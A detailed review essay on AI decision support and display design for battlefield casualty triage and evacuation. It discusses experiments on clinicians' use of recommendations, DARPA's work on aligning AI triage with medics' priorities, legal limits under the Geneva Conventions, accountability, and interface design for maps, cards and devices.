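A recommendation is quicker to read and can make a medic reconsider a first impression. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed 19 hospital physicians about a support system for treating injured children. Seventeen wanted it to show a recommended treatment, but only three wanted to know how well the underlying model performed. In separate interviews, one physician objected to a display that gave only a risk level, asking "is it recommended, or is it not?" The physicians also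 wanted to be free to ignore advice they thought was wrong.

Delegating the decision to the system is the fastest design, and the only one that works when nobody is free to look at a screen. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* that delegation is urgently needed where people must decide within seconds and human oversight would take too long. Few evacuation decisions must be made that quickly. If a ground robot needs 42 minutes for each further casualty, a medic who spends ten seconds checking the system's ranking adds little delay. Delegation makes more sense when one medic faces 40 casualties, or when the medic is among the wounded, because otherwise there may be no ranking at all.

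### An experiment with trauma clinicians

Mastrianni and colleagues compared the first two designs in an online experiment with 35 clinicians from six US hospital systems, nearly half of them surgeons in training. Each watched 12 videos based on real children treated for injuries at one hospital. A voice gave the ambulance crew's report and then the examination findings, much as a team leader would hear them at the foot of the bed. This took 91 seconds on average, and the clinician had another 30 seconds to finish deciding whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed a neurosurgical procedure. The researchers chose cases in which at least one decision was borderline.

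Three of the cases had no support. Three had a display that filled in the findings as the voice reported them and marked the abnormal ones. The other six had the same display, which also showed a risk estimate and a recommendation for each decision once the voice stopped. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its mistakes. Of the 12 recommendations each clinician was due to receive, nine were correct and three were wrong.

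One clinician had trouble with the videos, so the analysis covers 34 people and 816 decisions:

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and recommendation vs. no support | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 | 0.01 |
| Information alone vs. no support | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 | 0.33 |
| Information and recommendation vs. information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 | 0.15 |

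With an odds ratio of 1.80, a clinician who is right 56% of the time would be right about 70% of the time. The researchers found no difference in decision time.

The experiment did not show that adding a recommendation was better than information alone (third row). It also did not rule out a benefit from information alone, because the interval for that effect runs from a modest reduction in the odds to almost double.

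There is also some doubt about whether the recommendations caused the improvement. In 134 of the 408 decisions that were due to have one, the clinician had answered and moved on before it appeared. In another 194 the clinician stayed but kept an answer chosen earlier. By the paper's counts, clinicians settled on their final answer after the recommendation appeared in only 77 cases, or 19%. The accuracy of the early answers is just as puzzling:

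| Support | Correct, if the final answer came during the voice report | Correct, if it came afterward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 55% |
| Information | 55% | 65% |
| Information and recommendation | 64% | 68% |

Both displays showed the same kind of information until the voice stopped, yet the answers clinicians settled on during that time were right 64% of the time in one condition and 55% in the other. The recommendation had not yet appeared, so it cannot explain the difference. Clinicians who expected the system to check their answer may have thought harder, or the difference may be chance. Clinicians made few changes after seeing a recommendation. They corrected 15 wrong answers after correct advice and abandoned two right answers after wrong advice.

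Clinicians were not detectably more accurate when the recommendation was correct than when it was wrong (p = 0.47), but this test included all 408 decisions, most of which they had settled before any advice appeared. Among the 77 they settled afterward, they were right in 44 of 62 cases (71%) when the advice was correct and in 7 of 15 (47%) when it was wrong. These numbers are small, and the wrong recommendations all concerned borderline decisions, which were harder anyway. But we would also expect this pattern if wrong advice did harm, so the experiment does not show that wrong advice is safe.

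Eighteen clinicians said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 had ignored them. An emergency physician found even wrong advice useful because "it forces me to stop and think." A surgeon objected that many of these decisions rest on "values and not data."

The experiment is indirect evidence about battlefield use. The clinicians worked alone, on one patient at a time, and ran out of time in only eight of the 816 decisions. They also decided how to treat a child, rather than which of four soldiers to evacuate first.

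### Advice before or after the first judgment

In about half of the decisions, clinicians chose a first answer before hearing the examination findings, and they changed only 11% of their first answers. This makes it hard to time a recommendation. Waiting for more findings will make the system's advice more accurate but less influential, because the clinician may already have decided.

Mastrianni and colleagues review three experiments on how time pressure affects whether a system should inform, advise or decide. In one, Rastogi and colleagues showed participants a machine's prediction at the start of each task. Participants with more time were more likely to adjust their answers far enough away from a wrong prediction. In another, Cao and colleagues had participants answer first, then showed them the machine's recommendation. Participants with more time were more likely to replace their own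 answer with the recommendation.

Both results fit what psychologists call anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever came first. When time is short, people tend to stay with the machine's advice if they see it before answering and with their own answer if they give it first, so the order matters most then.

Swaroop and colleagues compared giving people advice before and after they made their own judgment. Under time pressure, participants who received advice first responded faster, with similar accuracy. None of the three experiments used experts, and the tasks included predicting students' performance, estimating counts and choosing medication, so the results may not carry over to medics, who have their own trained first impressions. Other research in the same review found that people who have to answer before seeing advice accept less of it, whether it is right or wrong, and find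 the system less useful.

These results suggest that the timing of advice should depend on the stage of triage. A medic who has just arrived among 40 casualties has no initial judgment for the system to bias, and early advice about whom to check can save a lot of walking. But if a medic is already examining a soldier with a belly wound and the screen shows green because the soldier's readings are still within normal limits, the medic may anchor on green and press less carefully on the abdomen. In that case, it is probably safer for the medic to choose a category first and for the system to give advice only if its category differs. No experiment has yet tested this approach with medics.

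Mastrianni and colleagues also suggest a kind of support that avoids part of the problem. The system could estimate how long it would take to get a missing piece of information, how likely that information is to change the decision, and how the patient's condition might change in the meantime. For the belly wound, it might advise the medic to check the pulse again in five minutes before giving away the last place in the vehicle.

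### Delegating to a machine that shares the medic's priorities

DARPA began its In the Moment program to study when people would hand decisions such as triage to a machine. As the agency explained in *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), developers usually test an AI system against answers that experts agree on. But trusted experts disagree about some triage decisions, which leaves no agreed answer to test against. The program borrowed an idea from medical imaging, where radiologists may draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places. Researchers accept a computer's line if it falls within the spread of the experts' lines. In the Moment applies the same reasoning to decisions and studies whether people are more willing to delegate to a system that shares their priorities.

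*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) presents 62 dilemmas, each testing one of six attributes, such as risk aversion, following protocol, or "moral desert," which means favoring patients who have behaved better. In one dilemma, an ambulance crew with room for one patient has just loaded an armed robber when they learn that the shop clerk he shot is in equally serious condition. Someone who values continuing care drives off with the robber, while someone who puts less weight on it may unload him and take the clerk.

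To give a language model a particular attitude, the researchers describe it in the instructions. They then present the dilemma five times with that description and five times with a description of the opposite attitude. Each option gets a score:

score = (times chosen with the wanted attitude) − (times chosen with the opposite attitude),

and the option with the highest score wins. With Llama 2, an open model that is now old, the share of choices matching the wanted attitude rose from about 50% to between 83% and 86%. This shows that the model can take on an attitude on request. In a demonstration in *ALIGN* (2025), a model set to high moral desert treated a person who had tried to stop a thief before it treated the thief, and gave moral merit as the reason.

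To match a system to a particular medic, researchers also have to measure the medic's priorities. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, gave people a series of triage dilemmas and turned each person's answers into a probability distribution, P, which shows how strongly and how consistently the person leans one way. They did the same for the AI, Q, and compared the two with a standard measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

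JSD(P, Q) = ½·D(P‖M) + ½·D(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

and D measures how far one distribution departs from another. The result is zero if the two patterns are identical, and it grows as they move apart.

In an early test with 32 military medics, physicians, nurses and paramedics, closer alignment did not predict more trust. A later test found a link for one attribute, saving as many lives as possible, but not for the other, the patients' later quality of life. The team then reanalyzed the same answers with a new scoring method and found a link for both. Because the researchers developed this method after seeing the first results, the finding needed to be confirmed with new participants.

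McVay, de Visser and colleagues report a larger test in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and an Army division in Hawaii, most of them combat medics, and analyzed results from 64. The four attributes were how much a person favors patients from their own unit (affiliation focus), favors patients who were not to blame for what happened (merit focus), protects their own safety, and searches for more casualties instead of staying with the current ones.

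Participants trusted an AI slightly more when its decisions were closer to their own (r = 0.22 with a single attribute and 0.23 with several), so alignment accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust. But when participants had to choose between an aligned AI and a baseline one, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. Kitware, one of the program's contractors, reports in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that 85% was the program's goal for its second phase, up from 60%.

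The two results are compatible, because even a slight preference can decide a forced choice. The choice was between two AI systems, and a medic who would not delegate to either still had to pick one, so the 85% figure does not measure how many medics would let an AI decide.

British scientists have since used the program's methods in their own trials. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a news story from the UK's defense laboratory, describes trials in October 2025 at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. The researchers measured how participants prioritized merit, affiliation, and the quality and quantity of life that treatment could save, first in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. Participants then reviewed the decisions of a "lead medic," played by an AI that was either aligned with them or not, and decided whether they would delegate to that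 medic. The story, published in March 2026, gives no results because the analysis was still to come.

The British participants learned only afterward that the lead medic was an AI, and participants in the tests that Cohn and colleagues describe did not know whether they were judging a person or a machine. Withholding this information keeps opinions about AI out of the measurement, but a medic in the field will know when they are dealing with an AI. Earlier research doesn't make clear how that knowledge would change the result. Smith and colleagues review one study that found people prefer humans for life-and-death decisions and another that found people delegate more readily to an AI.

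### Why trust is not accuracy

*DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust narrowly, as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions, and distinguishes it from technical measures such as error rate. Neither the correlation of 0.22 nor the 85% measures whether the casualties would have survived. Accuracy is hard to define in these dilemmas because the researchers wrote them to have no single right answer.

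People may trust a system because it agrees with them, even if they know little about the subject. Smith and colleagues gave triage dilemmas to 263 civilians who had no medical training and so lacked the expertise to judge whether a choice was good. Participants tended to trust a simulated decision-maker more when it made the same choice they did (odds ratio 1.87 for a higher trust rating).

A system that agrees with the medic more often can also be less useful as a check. Suppose a medic and a program each underrate the injuries of one in five casualties with internal bleeding. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss only one in 25 of these casualties. If the program always matches the medic's judgment, they both miss one in five, and the medic never sees a disagreement that might prompt a second look. The medic might well trust this second program more because it always agrees.

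The program aims to copy priorities rather than medical errors, but the two are not always easy to separate. Whether to search for more casualties or stay with those already found is partly a matter of temperament, but one choice can be better than the other, depending on how many people are still undiscovered and how badly they are hurt.

### Attributes and the Geneva rule

Some of these priorities conflict with the law of war. Under Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded person before another. The same article prohibits adverse distinctions based on nationality, race, religion, political opinion and similar grounds. Here is how the attributes compare with that rule:

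| Attribute | What a high setting favors | Is it an urgent medical reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation focus | Casualties from the medic's own unit | No |
| Merit focus, moral desert | Casualties who behaved well or were not to blame | No |
| Quality of life | Casualties likely to recover good function | Doubtful, since it concerns the result more than the urgency |
| Quantity of life | Saving as many people as possible | Often, since it depends on who can be saved |
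| Search or stay | Looking for further casualties | It can be, if someone undiscovered may be dying |
| Personal safety | The medic's own safety | No, but it affects where the medic can work more than who comes first |

The British trials tested the effect of affiliation by asking whom a medic would treat first when all the injuries were comparable. If only medical reasons can justify priority, the medic can't favour a casualty from their own unit even in this case, although nobody with a worse injury would have to wait. The medic would need a neutral way to choose, such as starting with the nearest casualty.

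Article 12 refers to the order of treatment. The order of evacuation is a separate decision, but the two can be hard to distinguish in practice. If two soldiers both need a surgeon and the vehicle has room for one, whoever chooses the passenger also chooses who has surgery first. A system that favoured the soldier from the medic's own unit would defeat the purpose of the rule, even if the wording arguably allowed it.

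The program models preferences such as favoring one's own unit because experts differ in them. Researchers need to measure these preferences to explain why experts disagree or why a medic refuses to delegate. DARPA also argues that one fixed set of values will not suit combat, where conditions and the commander's intent keep changing. Measuring a preference does not mean approving of it, and the program has a team that advises on ethical and legal questions, according to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023).

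Problems arise when developers build the preferences they have measured into a system. McVay and colleagues aligned their AI with the combined profiles of real participants on all four attributes, including affiliation and merit. A fielded system that did this would apply one medic's favoritism to every casualty, and the medic would probably trust it more as a result.

One remedy is to make only some attributes adjustable. In *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system*, written for the British triage drone ATRACT, Lee, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) propose combining fixed limits, which no instruction can override, with learned behavior inside those limits. They name the Geneva Conventions as one source of such limits and expect clinical need to guide who comes first. Designers could then fix affiliation and merit at zero and let medics adjust only attributes such as tolerance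 for risk. This would not remove every bias, because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a drone trained mostly on pictures of light-skinned soldiers might miss injuries on darker skin even if no one chose to give those soldiers lower priority.

### Who answers for the decision

The ATRACT framework leaves decisions about triage categories, treatment and evacuation priority to qualified personnel. The medic decides whether and how to use the drone's information, and must be able to explain afterward how and why they made a decision based on it. Developers must make each recommendation traceable to its data and algorithms. A supporting checklist has a short set of scored questions, followed by a longer questionnaire in which the team records its ethical reasoning. Lee and colleagues published the framework as a position paper before the drone had reached the testing phase.

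Suppose the system rates the soldier with the belly wound green, the medic leaves him for the second trip, and he dies. Under the framework, the medic is responsible. Whether that is fair depends on what the medic could have known. If the screen showed only a green dot, the medic could not see that the soldier's heart rate was rising. The people who set the program's limits, approved the system and trained the medic also made decisions that contributed to the death. Lee and colleagues accept that accountability must cover design, deployment and training as well as use, but the framework does not set out how to divide the blame for a particular death.

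When a medic overrules the system's recommendation to evacuate a casualty first, an investigator may later find a record of that advice. Clinicians in the study by Mastrianni and colleagues worried that ignoring a recommendation could bring legal trouble or make teammates distrust them. A surgeon in training expected to be more afraid to go against the AI in real time, while having "no idea how accurate it is." If overruling the system carries a risk of blame and following it carries none, a medic has a reason to follow advice that seems wrong. A recommendation can therefore reduce the medic's authority over a decision for which the medic is still fully responsible.

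An information display still has this problem, since a record could also show that a falling blood pressure was on the screen. But the record would not contain an instruction that the medic disobeyed.

Outcomes alone are a poor basis for judging either kind of decision. Lee and colleagues note that losing five of ten casualties might count as a poor result in a fairly safe place, while saving one of ten might count as a success under enemy fire. A fair review would need a record of what the screen showed at the time, which readings were measured and which inferred, and what the medic chose. The system can log all of this, so nobody has to write it down under fire.

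Mastrianni and colleagues recommend that institutions also set out in advance what authority and legal protection each team member has. For evacuation, such a policy would have to cover at least the medic who assigns the category and the coordinator who sends a vehicle based on it.

Delegation is harder to fit into any such policy. In 2023 DARPA expected In the Moment to lead to both fully automated decisions and semi-automated ones that a person could override. Kitware says the second phase aims at "human-off-the-loop" delegation, in which nobody reviews each decision. Lee and colleagues expect later triage drones to become more autonomous, but explicitly exclude fully autonomous ones from their framework. They require the medic to explain each decision, which would not be possible with full autonomy. A medic who let a system rank 40 casualties could explain why he delegated the task, but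 probably not why the system ranked a soldier with a belly wound eleventh.

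## Designing the display

A medic can question a ranking only if the screen shows where it came from. The designer has to decide how much of that to show, to whom and on what device, with little direct evidence. Salmela, Okkonen and Heikkiniemi (2025), in *State-of-the-Art in Human-Centric Studies of AI-Enhanced Situational Awareness*, closely examined 135 journal articles from the security field. They discarded 95, mainly because the researchers had tested how well a model performed but not whether it helped its users. The most useful experiments studied people driving robots through mazes and buildings rather than casualty care.

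### What appears first

A medic among 40 casualties and a coordinator with two vehicles need different opening screens. The medic needs to know which casualty to check next and which ones nobody has checked yet. The coordinator needs to know how many casualties in each category are waiting at each pickup point, and when the next vehicle can get there.

Crossman, Marinier and Olson, in *A Hands-Off, Multi-Robot Display for Communicating Situation Awareness to Operators*, describe SAGE, a display designed around such needs rather than the data the robots produced. It helped two people supervise 14 ground robots in a 2010 competition. At least half the screen always showed the whole area. Panels opened at the side when something happened, such as a robot finding a dangerous object, and higher-priority events went to the top. Over the three phases of the competition, SAGE displayed all 128 high-priority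 events but only 45 of the 78 medium-priority ones, because it ran out of panels.

A casualty display can't leave people out. In *Design for AI-enhanced operator information ergonomics in a time-critical environment*, Okkonen, Hakulinen and colleagues propose a safer rule for officers who direct fighter aircraft, in which everything stays visible and the AI only highlights what it ranks highest. They had planned a user test but had not yet run it. For 40 casualties, 12 of them flagged, a display that followed this rule would show 12 strong marks, 28 weaker ones and a count of the people nobody has assessed.

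Panels in SAGE also sometimes popped up and vanished because the robots' software assigned a task and quickly withdrew it. If a casualty's pulse hovers around a limit, the displayed category could flicker in the same way. Designers can prevent this by raising the category at once but lowering it only after the reading has stayed normal for some minutes.

### Placing casualties on a map

On a map that covers a whole platoon's position, four casualties in one ditch appear as a single point. SAGE kept its robot markers at a fixed size when the view zoomed out, so they stayed readable. But fixed-size markers overlap, and one casualty's marker can hide another's. A single marker showing the number 4 and the color of the most urgent casualty would avoid this.

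SAGE's robots often reported one object several times, so the software merged reports from the same spot. This removed 46 of 156 events and kept the screen clear. The same rule is risky for casualties because it could merge two soldiers lying side by side. The University of Pennsylvania system might make this mistake. A marker reading "1 or 2 casualties" would show the uncertainty until someone checked.

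Vehicle positions go out of date quickly. To avoid jumps, SAGE moved each marker smoothly from its last reported position to the next, which left it about one report behind. Its robots reported once or twice a second, so the delay hardly mattered. If an evacuation robot reported only once a minute, as the soldiers' radios do in the Polish system, it could be well away from its marker:

greatest error = speed × age of the last report = 15 km/h × 1 minute = 250 m.

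A circle that grows around the marker until the next report arrives would show this error better than a smoothly moving dot.

### Combining the map with video

Most robot displays put the camera picture in one window and the map in another. If the robot is heading south with its camera turned left, the operator has to work out which part of the map the picture shows. Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks (2007), in *Ecological Interfaces for Improving Mobile Robot Teleoperation*, tested a display that shows this directly. It lays the map on the floor of a three-dimensional scene, draws obstacles as walls and places a model of the robot among them. The video appears on a panel placed in the direction the camera is facing. The operator sees the scene from slightly above and behind the robot.

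They compared this combined view with separate windows in a series of experiments:

| Task | Participants | Result with the combined view |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a set route, simulated robot | 32 | 15% faster, 87% fewer collisions |
| Follow a set route, real robot | 8 | 51% faster, 93% fewer collisions |
| Explore an unknown room, simulated | 60 | 30% failed to finish, against 57%; finishers were 34% faster |
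| Drive a maze with a delay of 0, 0.5 or 1 second, simulated | 18 | 27%, 26% and 19% faster |
| Look for flags with a movable camera, simulated | 88 | 37% faster, 91% fewer collisions |
| Identify people in a cave within six minutes, simulated | 18 | 19% more places identified, 44% fewer collisions |
| Find hidden objects in a building, real robot | The same 18 | No more objects found and no faster overall; 10% less time to identify each one |

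In the route-following experiment, the combined view also reduced workload, as measured by participants' own ratings and by how they steered. Another experiment suggests why. In a simulated maze, people using separate windows drove more slowly with both map and video than with the map alone. In the combined view, adding the video did not slow them down, and in a real building this combination gave the fastest times. Nielsen and colleagues hypothesize that separate windows compete for attention.

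The researchers draw three design principles from their results. The display should put all information in a common frame of reference, so that the operator doesn't have to mentally rotate one picture to fit another. Movement on the screen should match the command, so that pushing the joystick forward moves the view forward whichever way the camera points. And the operator should be able to change the viewpoint, because driving is easier from close behind the robot and planning is easier from above.

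The evidence for the combined view is strong for driving and weaker for finding people. The search of a real building is the closest of these tasks to looking for casualties, and participants found no more with the combined view. They had no time limit, which may have hidden an advantage. All the experiments used flat floors, and Nielsen and colleagues expect that showing rough terrain would add to the operator's workload. Someone steering a robot toward the soldier with the belly wound should therefore probably have the combined view. A coordinator who never steers needs it less and could open the video only when an image might answer a question.

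### When the drone's picture is older than the robot's

A drone that flies ahead of a ground robot warns the operator early, but its picture of a place is out of date by the time the robot arrives. *Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Andersson and Othman, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, examines how this affects the person supervising both machines. The company that requested the study is developing a ground robot in response to a Swedish armed forces report on unmanned medical and casualty evacuation.

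In the experiment, thirty-three people, six of them with military experience, watched simulated videos of a robot on a supply run rather than a casualty evacuation. A corner of the screen showed the view from a drone about ten seconds ahead of the robot. The robot stopped wherever a parked truck or a stack of logs might block the road. In one mission it then drove on by itself, and in the other it asked the participant either to let it continue or to take over. In half of the cases analyzed, the drone's picture showed a blocked road while the robot's own camera showed a clear one.

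| Measure | Robot decides | Robot asks the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload (20-point scale) | 6.5 | 6.3 (no significant difference) |
| Feeling of responsibility (1 to 7) | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Perceived reliability of the system (1 to 7) | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Took over when the pictures agreed | not possible | 7.6% of decisions |
| Took over when the pictures conflicted | not possible | 31.8% of decisions |

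The road was actually clear in both of the last two rows, so the old picture led people to intervene unnecessarily about four times as often. On an evacuation run, each unnecessary intervention would take up the operator's time and might delay the vehicle.

Participants decided no more slowly when the pictures conflicted, but this result is doubtful. Because of a production error, most of the videos replayed the drone's picture four to seven seconds before the robot asked for a decision, so participants could decide early. The workload result is also weak, because each mission lasted only about ten minutes and nobody who took over had to drive.

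The thesis concludes that a robot that asks for help, combined with a drone view that shows how old its images are, best supports situational awareness. The experiment can't support the part about automation, because participants rated their own awareness only once, at the end, rather than after each mission. On average, they rated themselves 5.4 out of 7 for perceiving the relevant information, 5.0 for understanding how the situation was developing and 5.2 for reacting appropriately.

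The case for showing the age of each feed comes mostly from participants' comments. Several didn't know when the replayed picture had been taken, and two believed that the drone was following the robot. The drone view had been wrong half the time, but 24 of the 27 who answered the question wanted to keep it, mainly to plan ahead. Andersson and Othman therefore propose displaying the time difference between drone and robot. They also propose a wheel for winding the drone's video back and a map icon that shows where each picture comes from. They have not tested this design, but labeling a picture with its age is easy, and a medic would read "road blocked" very differently if the label showed that the picture was 40 minutes old.

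### Showing the quality of the radio link

Updates about a casualty may stop because of a radio problem rather than a change in the patient's condition. A weak signal can also strand a robot with someone on board. Robot displays commonly show signal strength as a percentage or a row of bars, which doesn't help the operator decide which way to drive.

In *A New UGV Teleoperation Interface With Network Connectivity Awareness*, Parasuraman, Caccamo and colleagues (2017) put a colored border around the robot's video feed, green on the side where the signal was stronger and red where it was weaker. Participants had up to three minutes to steer a small robot through a maze and find symbols on the walls, and the run ended early if the link failed. The analysis covers 20 people, ten with the border and ten with ordinary signal bars.

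Participants with the border found 4.5 symbols on average, against 2.6 without it. They also continued for longer (168 seconds against 121), which accounts for much of the difference. Dividing the average number of symbols by the average time gives about 1.6 symbols a minute with the border and 1.3 without. Participants with the border reported slightly more mental effort (55 against 49 on a scale of 150) and had more collisions (0.8 against 0.4 per run). Neither of these increases was statistically significant, but with groups of ten, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

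Parasuraman and colleagues conclude that the border significantly reduces lost connections. But four of ten people lost the link with the border and six of ten without it, a difference that was not significant in their own test. There is better evidence that people with the border drove where the signal was stronger.

Only the person steering needs to know the direction of the signal. A coordinator will find it more useful to see the time since each vehicle's last report and a warning if the planned route crosses an area where earlier vehicles lost contact.

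### Showing the system's plan and reasons

Researchers use the term agent transparency for displays that expose an automated system's current goal, the reasoning behind it and the outcome it expects. For the soldier with the belly wound, these might be:

- Goal: send him on the first trip.
- Reasoning: his heart rate has risen from 80 to 105 in ten minutes, and he has a wound in the abdomen.
- Expected outcome: he reaches the aid station in 22 minutes if he goes first, or 64 if he goes second.

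Each line gives the medic something different to check. The medic can see from the goal whether the system is set up to do the right thing. If the reasoning leaves out that the soldier has just been running, the medic can discount the heart rate. The expected outcome shows how much harm a mistake would do, and the medic may know that the road is worse than the software accounts for.

SAGE displayed each robot's goal with a line from the robot to its destination. Crossman and colleagues report that some competition judges found the display useful, partly because it showed which threats the robots had information about and their planned next actions. The team won, but the competition allowed no comparison of performance with and without SAGE, so the win doesn't show that these features helped. Andersson and Othman also recommend displaying the system's confidence, based on earlier research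 rather than their own experiment.

Information that makes the AI more transparent takes time to read, and users may not want all of it. Few of the physicians whom Mastrianni and colleagues surveyed wanted to know how well the model performed. A reasonable design would keep the goal and expected outcome in view and put the reasoning, trend graphs and raw video one tap away. It should also keep in view which findings are missing, because a medic who doesn't know that something is missing has no reason to look for it.

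### Uncertain, missing and old data

SAGE displayed each kind of uncertainty differently. It drew walls more faintly the lower the software's confidence that they existed. It faded people and other moving objects the longer they went unseen. Ground that no robot had explored stayed dark, so an operator could distinguish it from ground that had been explored and found empty.

Dark ground would suit a casualty map, but fading needs more care. A moving object that fades from the map has probably gone somewhere else, but a casualty whose sensor fails is probably still lying there, so the old reading should fade while the person's marker stays. SAGE used faintness to show both doubt about walls and the age of information about moving objects. If a casualty display did the same, a faint mark could mean a poor reading taken just now or a good one from 20 minutes ago. Printing each reading's age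 would avoid the confusion.

Information about a casualty also goes out of date at different rates. An abdominal wound will still be there in an hour, but a bleeding soldier's pulse may have changed within ten minutes. Even short delays matter. *Candidate Passive Sensor Suite Technologies for Tactical Combat Casualty Care Environments*, by Stoor-Burning, Gaudaen and colleagues, describes a U.S. Army trial of three sets of prototype sensors in which lags in the vital-sign displays made users doubt that the equipment was reliable.

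The most dangerous confusion is between "no sign of injury" and "not assessed." A blank space can mean either, and so can a green dot if the software treats missing readings as normal, as may have happened in the Polish test. To prevent this, the software has to store the two as different values from the start, because a display can't separate them later. For the abdomen, a display could use these entries:

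| What has happened | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| Someone or something found a wound | "Wound, left abdomen," with source and time |
| A camera saw part of the area and found nothing | "No wound seen, front only," with source and time |
| A sensor tried and failed | "No reading," with the reason if known |
| Software inferred a finding from other signs | "Probable, not observed," with the signs it used |
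| Nobody has looked | "Not assessed," with a symbol of its own |

Similarly, the marker for the overall category should be an empty outline rather than green when too few findings are available. Detectors can leave most findings blank, as they did in the Carnegie Mellon trial. Much of the map would then be empty outlines, and the medic would get little help in choosing where to go. But the map would be accurate, and it would show which people still needed someone to look at them.

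The AI's confidence is harder to display honestly. A figure such as 80% is useful only if about 80 in 100 casualties given that figure belong in the predicted category, and developers can check this only against real cases. Until they have, a plain description such as "two of five vital findings missing" is more useful to the medic.

### The same casualty as a dot and as a card

Suppose the software now rates the soldier with the belly wound as urgent. One display shows a red dot on the map. Another shows this card, with values invented for the example:

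| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Category | Urgent, suggested by software, no medic has confirmed it |
| Confidence | Moderate: pulse trend and wound agree, but blood pressure is missing |
| Measured | Pulse 118, up from 80 in 15 minutes; breathing 24 (chest sensor, 20 seconds ago) |
| Seen | Small wound, left abdomen (drone picture, 9 minutes ago) |
| Missing | Blood pressure: no signal. Back: not assessed. Alertness: not assessed |
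| Position | Last report 4 minutes ago |

The red dot shows only that the software has put someone near that point in its top category. That person could be a healthy soldier who has been running, or one with a loose sensor, as in the Polish test. It could also be a casualty whom another medic has already treated. A medic who is busy with a tourniquet cannot judge from the dot whether it is worth stopping to walk over.

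The card shows the medic that the pulse reading is recent, that the pulse is rising and that a camera has detected a wound in the abdomen. Together these signs fit internal bleeding but don't prove it. The medic also knows that nobody has examined the soldier's back and that the missing blood pressure should not count as normal. The fairly clear next step is to feel for a pulse at the soldier's wrist, ask him a question and turn him over. For the soldier who had been running, the card might show a pulse of 150, no wound seen from either side and a position that keeps changing, and the medic could leave him for later.

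A card takes longer to read than a dot. If a dot takes one second and a card ten, reading all 40 cards takes 6 minutes and 40 seconds, while reading only the 12 flagged ones takes two minutes. It therefore makes sense to put dots on the map and open a card with a tap. The dot can also show a few details, such as an empty center if no medic has confirmed the category and a small number for the minutes since the last reading.

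### Phone, tablet, headset or command-post screen

A phone is the easiest device for a medic on foot to carry. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed a phone app called BATDOK for such medics. According to Holstein's *Embedded Air Force researchers develop innovative battlefield medical technology*, the researchers joined medics on missions to design it. The app collects readings from commercial sensors and lets one medic monitor several patients. Stone's *The (battlefield) doctor is in … your phone* describes an airman wearing it on the wrist. This frees both hands but leaves less room for a card like the one above. According to AFRL's *BATDOK Battlefield Assisted Trauma Distributed Observation Kit* (2024), BATDOK can run without an internet connection and send records to treatment facilities over military data links.

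The Defense Post's *US Air Force Tests Smartphone Application for Joint Medical Documentation* (2023) reports that BATDOK is updated every two weeks and quotes a developer who says that users helped design every button and menu. Defense Advancement's *AFRL Invention Supports Joint Military Needs with Mobile Medical Documentation* describes how the US military chose the app in 2022 as its joint record for care at the point of injury and on the way to hospital. NextGen Defense reports that BAE Systems is helping to add remote monitoring and AI decision support. The company expects shorter response times and better survival but gives no data. Public accounts of BATDOK describe feedback and exercises but do not report how often medics misread the screen or how quickly they make decisions with it.

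A tablet can show more than a phone, and one tablet system has been used in combat. *From Paper to Digital Medical Documentation in the Field* (Hadar, Shimon and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital casualty card that the Israeli military began using within two weeks of starting the project in the 2023–24 war. The medic taps injured areas on a drawing of the body and picks treatments from lists, but has to type in vital signs. The record is saved to a chip in a plastic tag around the casualty's neck, and the next team reads the chip with its own tablet.

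The tag was the third attempt at a way to transfer records. The first version passed them between tablets by scanning a code on the screen, but lining up the code took too long in combat. The second required medics to hold two tablets close together, which caused delays under fire. Between October 2023 and June 2024, 1,175 of 2,984 casualties (39%) arrived with a digital record. In the 2014 Gaza operation, 82 of 704 (12%) had arrived with any record from before the hospital. The comparison is rough because the two wars differed in other ways and many units received the tablets only partway through. The figures also measure only whether a record existed, not whether it was accurate or changed anyone's care.

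To get the system into use quickly, the Israeli team left out sensors and live data transfer, and for security the tablets can't transmit by radio. The record therefore arrives only when the casualty does. It helps the surgeon who receives the soldier with the belly wound, but the coordinator deciding whether to send a vehicle for him still depends on the radio request.

The US Army prototypes instead try to record care without any typing. Cameras, microphones and sensors on the medic and casualty collect data that software could later turn into a casualty card. In simulated casualty care, users gave the three systems between 60 and 87 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and the testers counted 60 as a pass. Only one camera produced usable video in full sun, indoors and in low light. The scores don't show how a medic would cope with several casualties at once, which Stoor-Burning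 and colleagues list among the problems still to solve.

So far there is less evidence on this point for ATRACT, the British triage drone. Neither the experiment by Ahmad and colleagues nor the ethics framework by Lee and colleagues tests whether medics read the drone's output correctly.

Headsets keep information in view while both hands are busy, and researchers have tried smart glasses for triage. Okkonen and colleagues planned to compare a flat screen with virtual-reality goggles for controllers at a desk. They would pause a simulated air battle and ask participants what was happening and what would happen next. Goggles that block the view would be dangerous for a medic under fire, and even see-through glasses can hide part of the casualty.

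A coordinator in a command post can use larger screens. Andersson and Othman propose two, one showing a large planning map and mission information, and the other showing the robot's camera view, the drone's picture and the state of both vehicles. A tablet can do some of this work near the front, including commanding an evacuation robot. On any device, the medic and coordinator should see the same category and time of last assessment for each casualty, or the coordinator may plan around an old category.

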